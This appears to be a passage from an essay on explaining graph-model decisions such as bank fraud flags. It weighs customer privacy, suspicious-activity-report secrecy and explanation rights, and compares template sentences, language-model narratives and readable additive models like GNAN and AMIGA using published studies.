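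An authority can't review every letter that a bank sends, so the bank needs wording that is accurate without exposing anyone. These are some options for account A:

| Wording | Does it give the main reason? | What it reveals about others |
|---|---|---|
| "B forwards 90% of its incoming money within a day, and C forwards 80%." | yes | the behaviour of two named customers |
| "The accounts you exchange money with forward 60% on average. Below 33%, we would not have flagged you." | yes | an average over three accounts |
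| "The payment patterns of your contacts counted most." | yes, but vaguely | very little |
| "You forward half of your incoming money within a day." | no | nothing |

The last version is the easiest to clear with a privacy team but the worst explanation. If a bank simply told its language model never to mention other customers, the model would be more likely to write this version or invent a reason, such as the account's age.

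The average is a reasonable compromise, but it can still reveal one person's figure. If a customer has only one contact, the average is that contact's own ratio. A customer could also work out B's ratio by comparing two explanations. If she stopped dealing with B and asked again, the bank would report an average of 45% over two accounts instead of 60% over three. Three times 60% minus twice 45% is 90%, which is B's ratio. A program could refuse to report averages over very few accounts and avoid reporting a new one after a small change in the customer's contacts.

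Regulation B has no comparable procedure for submitting other customers' data to an authority. A US lender must state the principal reasons for a decision against an applicant. If it can't lawfully disclose why her contacts counted against her, it may be better off not using those contacts in credit decisions.

### Reports that the customer must not know about

A bank that suspects money laundering has to report it to the authorities and keep the report secret. In the United States, it can't reveal a suspicious-activity report or any information that would show one exists. The underlying transactions aren't secret merely because a report mentions them. The EU's current anti-money-laundering directive forbids banks to tell the customer or anyone else that they have made a report or that an analysis for money laundering is under way.

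A faithful narrative could break these rules. Telling a customer "The model flagged your account for possible money-mule activity" comes close to disclosing an analysis. Links between accounts make the problem worse, because an explanation to one customer can warn another. For example, if the bank has already reported B and tells A's owner that B's payments caused the flag, she might tell B's owner, who could then move the money.

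Leaving out the reason for a freeze can also reveal that the bank has filed a suspicious-activity report. If a bank normally explains its freezes and sends a vague letter only after filing a report, customers will learn what the vague letter means. It is safer to use the same wording for every freeze of a given kind, whether or not the bank has filed a report. A language model that writes to customers also shouldn't receive the reporting status in its prompt, because it could reveal that status to them. *KONTOGRAPH*'s drafts for suspicious-activity reports, for example, would have to stay out of any system that answers customers' questions.

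These secrecy rules limit the right of access under the GDPR, which lets national or EU law restrict that right where necessary and proportionate. Article 86 also allows exceptions under other laws. None of these provisions allows a bank to give a false reason. A bank that can't explain a freeze can truthfully say that it is unable to give further details, though this doesn't help the customer. The bank can still give its own investigators the full narrative.

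### Do technical explanations satisfy these rights?

Some scholars doubt that explainable AI tools can deliver what European law promises. The legal scholar Łukasz Górski has called technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". In a systematic review, Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber conclude that research meant to connect these tools with the law mostly fails to do so. An opinion piece from the research programme AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 will probably have limited practical effect, partly because it overlaps with the GDPR.

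The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) states that the explanation must enable a person to "understand and challenge" the decision. The European consumer organisation BEUC demands the same of Article 86 in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). A list of Shapley values can be accurate without helping a person challenge the bank's decision.

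Others think a simple technical explanation can be enough. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argued in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2018) that people can understand and contest a decision if they learn what would have changed it, even without a description of the model's inner workings. The judgment in CK's case partly supports them, because it allows a national court to accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

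That approach has a weakness with graph models if the bank varies only the customer's own behaviour. Account A would still have been flagged if it had forwarded nothing. Telling the account holder that nothing she could have done differently would have changed the result is faithful to the model, but it leaves her with little to contest.

The counterfactual is more useful if it includes the customer's links, which are also data about her. For example, the bank could tell her that it wouldn't have flagged her without her payments to and from two of her contacts. She may well guess which contacts the bank means, so the bank would first have to settle the questions of privacy and secrecy. She could then explain that one contact is, say, a club treasurer who collects fees and pays them straight to a sports centre. The GDPR gives her the right to explain this to a person at the bank, and an investigator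 could check it.

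## When is a template or a simpler model the better choice?

A bank that has to give the true reason for a decision can use a program to put the explainer's findings into fixed sentences instead of letting a language model write freely. This prevents most of the errors that language models make. The bank could also switch to a graph model whose contributions people can read directly, and then it wouldn't need an explainer. If it keeps the language model's narrative, it can at least print the subgraph next to it.

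### Filling in fixed sentences

A template for account A needs blanks for two factors and their contributions. Filled in, it might read: "The factors that raised the score most were B's pass-through ratio (+1.8) and C's pass-through ratio (+1.6)."

The program copies the names, signs and order from the list of contributions, so it can't cite the account's age, skip B or reverse a direction. It also copies the explainer's mistakes, so if the explainer had swapped B and D, the sentence would name D. Templates also fail when a case doesn't fit them, as with *KONTOGRAPH*'s alert based on "0 related payment(s)". Someone has to write a new template for each kind of finding, for example that neither B nor C is decisive alone but the two together are.

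In *Saliency Map Verbalization*, Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2022) compared template-based explanations with explanations written by GPT-3.5, which they added in a later revision. The explanations were for a text classifier, not a GNN. It sorted film reviews by sentiment and news articles by topic, and an explainer scored each word's importance to its answer. Ten people with a background in computational linguistics read the input and an explanation, guessed the classifier's answer, and rated the explanation from 1 to 7.

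| | Reviews, template | Reviews, GPT-3.5 | News, template | News, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct guesses | 87.5% | 94.1% | 79.5% | 77.6% |
| helpfulness | 4.46 | 5.80 | 4.65 | 5.63 |
| ease of understanding | 4.67 | 5.88 | 4.90 | 5.77 |

Participants preferred GPT-3.5's text for both kinds of input, but it improved their guesses only for film reviews. The researchers deleted the predicted label from GPT-3.5's text, but participants could still have inferred it from the remaining words, which may explain part of the improvement.

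GPT-3.5 also made errors that a template rules out. It once changed a reviewer's "good premise" to a "bad premise", and it often misread negative importance scores when the predicted sentiment was also negative. But it sometimes flagged the classifier's answer as apparently wrong, which no template would do.

Other studies found the same preference but did not test understanding. *On Explaining Recommendations with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that 97 people clearly preferred Llama 2's explanations of product recommendations to simpler baselines. In a pilot reported in *LLMs for XAI* (2024), twelve participants preferred narratives and four preferred charts. But when Feustel and colleagues asked experts about factual correctness, templates scored far higher on Shapley values.

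The case for templates depends on which language model the bank would otherwise use. The strongest models rarely reverse a direction, so a template would prevent few such errors. Small models often do, so a bank limited to one would do better with a template, even though its sentences are stiff.

### Rephrasing what a program has verified

A compromise is to fill in a template and let a language model change only the wording. Stragier and Jean included this option in a 25-participant pilot study of a recommender system. They found signs that people consider language-model text more engaging, but the answers varied too much for firm conclusions.

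For account A, a program could confirm three statements by rerunning the fraud model: B raised the risk, C raised the risk, and the bank would not have flagged A if both were removed. The language model would then only have to join these statements into a paragraph. It wouldn't have to choose the factors or work out whether each one raised or lowered the risk, which are the steps where small models fail most.

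He and Martens found, however, that revising a text for better flow can blur the ranking of the factors, so the bank still has to check the reworded text. If the text fails the check, the bank can print the original sentences.

### Reading the contributions off the model

Templates do nothing about a bad explainer. Bechler-Speicher, Globerson and Gilad-Bachrach (2024), in *The Intelligible and Effective Graph Neural Additive Networks*, propose a graph model that doesn't need one. Their network, GNAN, computes the score of node i as a sum over all nodes j and all features k:

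score of i = Σ (1/n) × ρ(1/(1 + d)) × f_k(j's value for feature k)

Here d is the number of links between i and j, and n is the number of nodes at that distance from i. GNAN learns one curve, f_k, for each feature and another, ρ, for distance. The features never mix, so each term in the sum is a contribution.

The old fraud model has this form, plus a constant of −3. It leaves the pass-through ratio unchanged, and ρ is 2 for the account itself, 6 for direct neighbours and zero for all other accounts. B's term is therefore 1/3 × 6 × 0.9 = 1.8. Account A has been easy to explain because its bank uses an additive model.

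Even exact contributions can be divided among nodes in more than one way. Álvarez-Rodríguez, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions*, give the example of two linked nodes, u and v, whose features are worth 1 and 0. Each node's score is the value of its own features plus half the value of its neighbour's, so the pair scores 1.5. GNAN's usual node scores are 1 for u and 0.5 for v, so a narrative could give v as a reason although its features added nothing. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues also provide a formula that credits each node for its own features, which gives u the whole 1.5.

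To avoid the ambiguity, Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues built a model called AMIGA. It finds motifs, small patterns of links that recur in the training data, and gives each atom in a molecule separate contributions for its type, its motifs and the combination of the two. For one molecule in a dataset about mutations, the score is

0.67 − 0.70 + 0.12 − 2.25 = −2.16

AMIGA's terms are a constant, the atom types, the motifs and the combinations. Three bromine atoms contribute −0.87 each, which is most of the total. A sentence reporting this would describe AMIGA's computation exactly, but a chemist couldn't learn from it what would happen if she removed the bromine.

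### What readable models cost in accuracy

In 2024, Bechler-Speicher and colleagues reported that GNAN was as accurate as ordinary GNNs. It came first or second on nine of 13 tasks. On the mutation data, it got 72.2% right, against 73.1% for the best ordinary model. The 2026 comparison by Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues is much less favourable to GNAN. In the first four rows of this table, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last two rows give prediction errors, so lower is better.

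| Task | Best ordinary GNN | GNAN | AMIGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 0.868 | 0.751 | 0.828 |
| NCI1 (chemical compounds) | 0.868 | 0.651 | 0.768 |
| PROTEINS | 0.811 | 0.821 | 0.733 |
| PTC-MR (chemical compounds) | 0.593 | 0.501 | 0.574 |
| dipole moment, error | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| polarisability, error | 0.44 | 2.66 | 3.35 |

The ordinary GNNs in the 2024 comparison were probably badly tuned. On polarisability, the error of a standard GNN called GIN fell from 4.67 in 2024 to 0.44 in 2026, while GNAN's fell from 4.28 to 2.66. A change of units can't explain why GIN's error fell so much more, because it would have affected both models equally. GNAN's error was slightly lower than GIN's in 2024 but six times as high in 2026, and the newer figures are the better guide for chemistry.

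The 2026 comparison's results are weaker evidence about banks, because all ten of its tasks involve scoring whole graphs, while a fraud model scores single nodes. The closest test to fraud detection is a 2024 task of predicting which workers a crowdsourcing platform had banned. GNAN scored 84.5 on that task and the best ordinary GNN scored 83.8, a difference within the noise.

Tree models are also an option in finance. *Inductive inference of gradient-boosted decision trees on graphs for insurance fraud detection* (2025) applies boosted trees to graph data and reports better results than popular graph methods. Investigators can trace the model's Shapley values back to particular nodes and edges. In *Detecting Fraud in Financial Networks* (2025), boosted trees and random forests detect fraud better than the paper's own GNN, and the paper presents explanations as the GNN's main advantage. Boosted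 trees and random forests are too complex to read directly, but both results weaken the argument that a bank needs a GNN for accuracy.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

The best-known argument for readable models comes from Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Rudin argues that if an explanation matched a model perfectly, people could use the explanation and discard the model. Every explanation of a black box must therefore be wrong somewhere, and if it is wrong in a tenth of cases, people don't know which ones.

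An explanation can predict a model's output from factors the model doesn't use. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica journalists approximated it with a formula that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin argues that COMPAS may rely only on factors that correlate with race, such as age and criminal history.

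Rudin's other main claim is that black boxes are seldom more accurate when the data have meaningful features. COMPAS uses over 130 factors, but three rules about age, sex and earlier offences do about as well on data from Broward County, Florida. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Interpretable results let the team correct the data, which helped far more. A later paper, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), adds that many models often fit a dataset with nearly equal accuracy, so a developer can choose a readable one.

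She proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would only require companies to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. She accepts that readable models take more work and expertise to build, and that companies earn less from a formula anyone can copy.

### Replies to Rudin

The logical point applies to explanations that stand in for the whole model, whereas a statement about one decision can be incomplete and still true. Rerunning the model without B and C can confirm that the bank would not have flagged account A without them, however opaque the model is. Rudin objects that such counterfactuals don't suffice for high-stakes decisions, partly because they ignore circumstances missing from the database, but they can be true even if she is right.

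*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that imperfect explanations can still help. People rely on human experts' explanations even though these often don't match how the experts reached their judgments either. The paper cites a study in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with highlighted images than with the AI's answer alone. But in the chest X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues, well-written explanations made doctors more likely to accept wrong advice, which suggests a limit to this defence.

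Readable models also need checking. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) quotes Jacovi and Goldberg, who call inherent interpretability "merely a claim that needs to be verified before it can be trusted". Some of the GNNs that Azzolin and colleagues tested, for example, supplied their own explanations but still pointed to irrelevant nodes. Additive networks are easier to check because anyone can add up the contributions and compare the total with the score.

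The evidence on whether readable models are less accurate is mixed. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 drug-research tasks in which opaque models were more accurate by a limited margin. It also describes a study of public-policy decisions that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and no inherent advantage in explainability for readable models. For graphs, the loss of accuracy from using a readable model looks substantial in chemistry and uncertain in finance. That is a good reason to adopt Rudin's weaker proposal, which only requires a company to compare the two kinds of model on its own data.

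A readable model doesn't make the language model reliable, however. Most of the measured error rates come from narratives that language models wrote with a correct list of Shapley values in the prompt. If a bank replaces its GNN with an additive model but keeps an error-prone language model to write the explanations, they can still be wrong.

### Text and picture together

Cedro and Martens's participants rated a narrative with the subgraph higher than either one alone, and newer surveys had similar results. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), adding text to seven kinds of explanation chart raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points out of 5 and perceived trust by 0.26. In *CHiRPE* (2026), five clinicians rated how well seven formats matched their reasoning. A chart with a narrative scored 6.0 out of 7, the narrative alone 5.8, and plots of single words 2.0.

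Actual performance may improve less. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) used two language models in place of readers to predict how a model's output would change. They were right in 57.9% of cases with a narrative and Shapley values and in 53.3% with Shapley values alone, a difference that could be due to chance. People may benefit more from a narrative than language models do, since many people can't read a Shapley plot. But the plot also does little to help those readers catch errors in the text.

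### Twelve specialists and a drug model

In *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing*, Huang, Chandak and colleagues (2024) tested a graph model's explanations with the people meant to use them. Their GNN, TxGNN, predicts which existing drugs might treat a disease, using a graph of about eight million links between diseases, drugs, genes and other medical concepts.

An explainer scores the links and shows the important ones as paths from the disease to the drug, without a language model. For a rare disorder that makes the body retain water, TxGNN ranked amyl nitrite among its top five drugs. A specialist can look up each step of the path, which runs from the disorder through the gene *AVPR2*, congestive heart failure and the gene *NPR1* to the drug.

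Five clinicians, five clinical researchers and two pharmacists each judged 16 predictions, 12 of which were correct. Their accuracy was 46% higher (p = 0.044) and their confidence 49% higher (p = 0.004) when they were shown the paths. They also took longer, apparently because they compared the paths with what they already knew. Eleven of the 12 participants found the predictions and explanations valuable.

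The result is encouraging but weaker than it looks, because eight of the 12 participants were unwilling to rely on TxGNN's predictions without explanations. Three quarters of the predictions were right, so anything that made these participants more trusting, even a meaningless path, would have raised their accuracy. A test with equal numbers of right and wrong predictions would separate better judgment from greater trust.

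There is separate evidence that the paths reflect what the model computed. TxGNN performed almost as well with only the links that the explainer scored above 0.5, about 15% of the total, as it did with all of them (0.886 versus 0.890, where 1 is perfect). With only the other links, it scored 0.628. These are averages, so a particular path can still be misleading.

### Who is reading

The right form depends on what the reader will do with the explanation and what a wrong reason would cost.

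| Reader | Cost of a wrong reason | Suitable form |
|---|---|---|
| refused applicant | she corrects or contests the wrong thing | a few template sentences, perhaps reworded |
| fraud investigator | she investigates the wrong account | a ranked list with the subgraph |
| clinician or drug researcher | an unsuitable treatment or a wasted trial | paths that she can look up |
| model auditor | a fault affecting every customer stays hidden | the model's own curves, or reruns |

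A refused applicant needs an explanation in words. The legal experts in *The explanation dialogues* (2025) found charts of Shapley values confusing and only partly suitable for a customer who wants to contest a decision. Laypeople also gained the most from added text in *ContextualSHAP* (2025), whereas experts preferred it short. But a wrong explanation also harms laypeople most. DHInsights, a digital-health site, reports an experiment on AI diagnosis in which a wrong answer lowered laypeople's accuracy by 14.6%, and by 21.1% when a language model explained the answer. A refusal letter needs only a few reasons, so getting them right matters more than avoiding a template's stiff wording.

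An investigator reads many explanations a day and can open the records herself. In the study by Feldhus and colleagues, participants rated templates 4.00 out of 5 for being concise and quick to read, and rated GPT-3.5's text 2.38. The investigator can see where to begin from a list that puts B and C first, next to a drawing of their links to A. A narrative is more useful when she has to hand a complicated case to a colleague.

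Medical specialists can check a path against published research, but only where research exists. *Generating explainable hypotheses for drug repurposing with graph neural networks* describes a manual check of a similar model's top predictions for 15 diseases. For 51.3% of those predictions, the literature contained no reported link. A fluent paragraph about such a drug could hide how little evidence supports the prediction, whereas a path at least shows which steps are known.

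Auditors need to know how the model treats everyone, which no explanation of a single case can show. *GnnXemplar* writes plain-language rules for a whole ordinary GNN, though the rules only approximate it. With an additive network, an auditor can inspect the model itself. GNAN's entire model for the mutation data fits into one figure and one constant. For the old fraud model, an auditor would need only the constant and three weights. The weight for the account's age is zero, which proves that age affects nobody's score.
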